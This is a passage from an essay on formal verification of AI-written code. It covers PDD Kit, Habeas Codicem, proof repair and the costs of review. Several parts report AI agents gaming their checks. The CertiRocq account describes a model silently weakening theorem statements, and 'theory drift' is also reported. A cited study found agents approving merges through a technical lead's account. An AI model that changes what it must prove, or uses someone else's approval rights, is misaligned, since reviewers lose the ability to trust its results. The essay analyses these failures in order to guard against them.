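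The reviewer doesn't have to wait for any of this if the agent finishes the proof before it opens the pull request. CI then only has to check the proof. But someone may still be waiting for the change itself. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) expects developers to skip a proof if it would be more trouble than a mistake.

Evidence on the extra cost is limited. Hickey cites an experiment in which requiring an agent to specify and verify its own code raised the cost of all five Rust components, by less than 40% for three of them and to almost 2.9 times for the most expensive. The experiment used one model and three runs per condition, so these figures are only a rough guide.

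Keeping rules in the same repository as the code has become more useful. A human developer may remember why a rule exists, but the next agent to edit the code might never see the conversation that led to the rule. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, therefore wants important rules in the build, so that the build fails when a change breaks one. But an agent with permission to edit the code can often edit the rules too.

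Facebook's experience with reporting problems during review is harder to apply to agents. Its developers ignored the nightly list of problems partly because they no longer had the old code in mind. An agent has to reread the code either way, so it could presumably work through a nightly list without much trouble. But a person would still be interrupted to review fixes to code they had stopped thinking about.

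For the same reason, a fix is no longer the most helpful thing to send with a bug report. Amazon's specialists sent fixes to save developers the time of writing them. Agents can now write fixes with little effort, but a maintainer who spends 10 minutes reviewing each one would need about 17 hours to review a hundred. A failing input that anyone can run, or a proof that the fix works, saves some of that time.

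### How PDD Kit works

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype that moves most of the human work to before the agent writes any code. GitHub Next, the research group of the code-hosting company GitHub, built it with Microsoft Research and published it in November 2026. PDD stands for proof-driven development. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A team plans a change in Chopin, GitHub Next's shared planning tool. PDD Kit reads the existing code and asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask.
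2. It records the answers in an "intent artifact", a document that connects what people meant with the formal specification. The plan also marks what the proof will have to take on trust.
3. Two reviewers must approve the plan.
4. PDD Kit turns the parts that it can formalise into a Verus specification. The rest, such as a user interface or someone else's cryptography library, gets an informal specification and tests.
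5. The coding agent writes the code, and Verus checks the proof. A language model also looks for gaps. Any gaps go back to the coding agent, while contradictions in the specification go back to the team.
6. The pull request arrives with receipts, which record whether each result comes from a proof or from tests. The reviewer reads these before merging.

GitHub Next designed the process to avoid what it calls "vibe verification", where a model writes its own specification and proves something too weak to matter. Settling the intent first should help. But in GitHub Next's diagram, the Verus specification comes after the two approvals, and the team needs no background in formal methods. People who understood the plan could therefore miss a mistake in translating it into Verus. The search for gaps may catch the mistake, but that search relies on another language model.

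GitHub Next illustrates the benefit of PDD Kit with two timelines. Today's workflow has a short plan and a long review, while PDD Kit's has a longer plan and a short merge. GitHub Next labels the widths of these stages "illustrative, not measured".

The two approvals could easily use up the time saved. In the earlier invented example, a proof saved 30 minutes of reading code, while the specification took 15 minutes to review and the verification report took 5. If two people review the specification, reviewing takes 35 minutes in total and the team loses 5 minutes. If two people would otherwise have read the code, the proof saves 60 minutes and the team gains 25. Neither figure includes the time spent answering PDD Kit's questions.

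Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Microsoft Research post, mentions one trial on the login code of a demonstration shop. The verifier exposed existing bugs, and the developer reviewed the intent without reading the generated code line by line. The summary includes no timings. Login code is a favourable case because rules about access tend to be short.

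Hickey's proposal is similar but puts more automatic checks before human review. It plants bugs, looks for unproved assumptions, and has a separate agent write examples from the original request without relying on the code. Hickey reports that a public Lean project already uses some of these checks every day, but much of the wider system is still a proposal.

### One rule in two workflows

GitHub Next's example of a rule is that only administrators get administrator tokens. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to show what it may do. Suppose a web service has a function, issue, that creates tokens, and that an administrator token lets its holder delete any account. The rule becomes:

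for every account a and request r, if issue(a, r) returns an administrator token, then a is an administrator.

In a workflow like Amazon's, a developer writes the function and a contract, a specialist may write the proof harness, and another developer reviews all three.

With PDD Kit, a team member states the rule in plain language, and the team first settles questions about what it should cover. For example, the service might be able to suspend an administrator's account without removing its administrator role. The team decides that a suspended administrator should not get an administrator token. It must also decide whether existing tokens should stop working when the service suspends their owner. If so, the team needs another rule, because this one covers only the creation of tokens. The team also has to require that active administrators can get a token, since a function that refused everyone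 would satisfy the original rule.

People make the following decisions in each workflow:

| Decision | Workflow like Amazon's | PDD Kit |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule mean? | The developer decides, often while writing the code | The team decides before the agent starts |
| What can the proof assume? | The developer and specialist choose, and the reviewer can object | Two reviewers approve the assumptions with the plan |
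| What should change if the proof fails? | The developer decides | The agent fixes the code, but the team decides if the rules conflict |
| Should the team merge the change? | A reviewer decides after reading the code, contract and harness | A reviewer decides after reading the receipts |

People still make nearly as many decisions, but they make most of them earlier and don't have to deal with routine proof failures. They save the most effort at the merge, and only if the receipts are good enough to replace reading the code.

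A useful receipt for this change could be short. It would state that Verus proved the rule for the `issue` function and that tests covered the library that signs the tokens. It would also list two assumptions: that the database records everyone's role correctly, and that no other function creates tokens. After reading the second assumption, a good reviewer would ask whether the password-reset code creates its own tokens without calling `issue`.

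Rules like this one already exist in real software. *A complete production webapp in Lean* describes a proof that a token without permission to write to-do items can't reach any tool that changes anything.

Too many questions from PDD Kit would become a burden. Pandey reports in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* that an early workflow at the software company Salesforce sent nearly every question to an engineer, including which command ran the tests. The team then separated lookup questions, whose answers are already in the code or its history, from judgement questions, which require someone to choose. In the token example, an agent can look up where the service stores people's roles, but a person has to decide what happens to suspended administrators.

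On one real feature at Salesforce, only one question needed a person's answer. Users needed a way to disconnect part of an app from its data, and the agents couldn't tell whether this should clear the whole value or keep the fixed part. The team chose to clear the whole value. This contradicted an assumption in the draft specification, so the agents updated the success criteria and tests before continuing. A second piece of work needed no human answers. Salesforce used tests, not proofs, but the distinction between questions that need a person and questions that don't would also apply to those that come before a proof.

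An agent can also treat a question that needs judgement as one it can answer by looking at the existing code. If the old code gives tokens to suspended administrators, an agent that searches the repository will find a clear answer to the question about suspension, but the old code's behaviour may be a bug that nobody has noticed.

### Rules that are hard to prove

Matsakis, who works at Amazon, is enthusiastic about Lean and Verus but thinks that many requirements don't suit them. One example is the requirement that a warning be displayed prominently, since "prominent" has no obvious mathematical definition. Other requirements are tedious to formalise, or are still changing too much for a precise statement to help.

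For these cases, Matsakis built a small tool called Habeas Codicem. Developers write requirements into a project's documentation, and the tool adds a test that passes only if an agent has explained how the project meets each one. The explanation goes into an evidence file with a list of the inputs the agent used. The list must include any function or test that someone has linked to the requirement. CI checks that the file exists and that the inputs are still accurate. These checks are quick and give the same answer every time, but CI can't check the explanation.

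Suppose every page offering an administrator token must show a prominent warning. The evidence file might list the code for the page and a test that the warning appears. If another agent redesigns the page, CI fails until an agent has reconsidered the requirement. This is useful, but much weaker than a proof. An agent could repeat the old explanation without looking carefully. And if someone adds a new token page without linking it to the requirement, the recorded inputs don't change, so CI still passes.

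Matsakis also wants agents to recheck old explanations even when nothing has changed, because a better model, or just another attempt, may find something the first one missed. This is the "correctness ratchet" of the title. Abenhaïm's audits suggest that repeated checking is worthwhile. The first four audits of the code against the frozen specification led to 10, 12, 9 and 21 corrections, so stopping after the third would have missed the most productive one. Each audit took 7 to 45 minutes, which is too slow for every small edit but reasonable overnight.

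A ratchet moves in only one direction, but a later agent could replace a correct explanation with a wrong one. Salesforce's workflow is stricter, because the agent that makes the final assessment can change a pass to a failure but not a failure to a pass.

Eisele's trial puts formal tools beside ordinary Java tests. The program tracks inventory stock, which must never become negative. An obvious version of the code checks that stock is above zero and then subtracts one. With one item left, two callers can both pass the check before either subtracts, which leaves stock at −1.

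The two callers take two steps each, so their steps can occur in six orders, four of which break the rule. Ordinary tests may still miss the bug because real callers rarely collide. Eisele had a coding agent build a test that forces the collision by holding both callers after the check. Another test tried a thousand stock levels on a function that does only the arithmetic. A proof could establish that this function is correct for every stock level, but the collision would still happen because it depends on the order of the steps.

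Eisele therefore also asked the agent for a Lean proof and a TLA+ model, which a model checker called TLC can use to explore every order of steps. As in Cherny's experiment, both the proof and the model are based on the agent's description of the program, so someone still has to confirm that the description matches the Java code.

The model can also stop matching the Java class later. If an agent rewrites the class but not the model, the model still passes. The test that forces the collision also passes, because it runs on a deliberately broken copy of the code. A team could fix part of this with Matsakis's method by recording the Java class as an input to the claim that the model matches it. Any change to the class would then fail CI until someone compares the two again. Verus avoids the problem for Rust because its proofs are about the program itself.

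### Who repairs a broken proof?

At Amazon, Chong and colleagues worried about what would happen to the proofs after the specialists moved on. Agents are an obvious replacement for them, and some repairs are easy. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) describes a test that rewrites programs without changing their behaviour and checks whether their Lean proofs still work. Some proofs broke because they depended on details of how the code was written, but changing a single name repaired many of them.

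Agents can also handle larger repairs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, a system that uses failed tests to repair a compiler and then updates any proofs the repair affects. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the software's purpose had grown. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs. Its original proof didn't cover data that programs can change after creating it. OpenAI's Codex agent helped repair the proofs for the extended version, but under human supervision.

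Supervision matters because an agent can make a proof pass by changing the statement it was meant to prove. The CertiRocq account describes the model silently changing statements to make them easier to prove, and calls this the most concerning behaviour observed.

The change can also happen gradually. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project that began with nine files of definitions and theorems and used ChatGPT to look for proofs. A later comparison with the original outline found changes to definitions, assumptions and the project's public claims. The paper calls this "theory drift", a series of edits that each seemed acceptable but together changed the task. In a comparison by name, 84 of 100 definitions and theorems had kept exactly the same formal content.

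In the token example, suppose the company adds a feature that lets support staff act on an administrator's behalf. The new code gives them administrator tokens, so the proof fails. An agent could make the proof pass by removing the tokens from the feature or by changing the definition of "administrator" to include support staff. The second change leaves the rule's wording untouched, so someone who looked only at the theorem would see no difference.

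An agent could also add a precondition that only administrators may call the function. Verus would then require all verified callers to meet it. But nothing enforces the precondition when unverified code calls the function, so the function can again give tokens to the wrong people.

Systems for repairing proofs restrict agents in different ways. *Event-B Agent* (2026) allows only a fixed set of edits, such as strengthening an invariant, and reruns all the proofs after each change to the model. This catches broken proofs, but a permitted edit can still change what the model means. Hickey would make the specification files read-only while the agent works, and Chaudhuri and colleagues also held their agents to an approved specification. If such a lock covers the definitions as well as the theorems, a reviewer can ignore routine repairs.

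Sometimes the specification does have to change. Expanding the definition is correct if the company wants support staff to have administrator tokens, but it creates a security hole if the company doesn't. No verifier can distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in what the company wants. A person should therefore approve changes to a specification, even if agents handle everything else.

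The approval also has to come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of the 263 merges under this rule, 71 (27%) had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. If two approvals protect the rule about tokens, agents must not have access to accounts that can approve changes.

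Approving each change separately may not be enough either. One team could approve the rule about administrator tokens while another approves a requirement that support staff can always get such a token. The two edits might be in different files and merge without warning. Hickey proposes an automatic search for an example that satisfies both specifications. If the search finds none within a set limit, it stops the merge and returns the question to the teams. Some of these alarms will be false, because the search can miss an example that exists.

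A proof may take longer than the company can wait for an urgent fix. Hickey suggests replacing the unproved part with a check that runs in the live program, and recording the proof as unfinished until an agent completes it. For the token function, the check would refuse to return an administrator token to anyone who isn't an administrator. This would prevent the security hole, but users might see an error caused by a bug that the team would have found before release if the proof had been finished. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable and how long the proof can stay unfinished.
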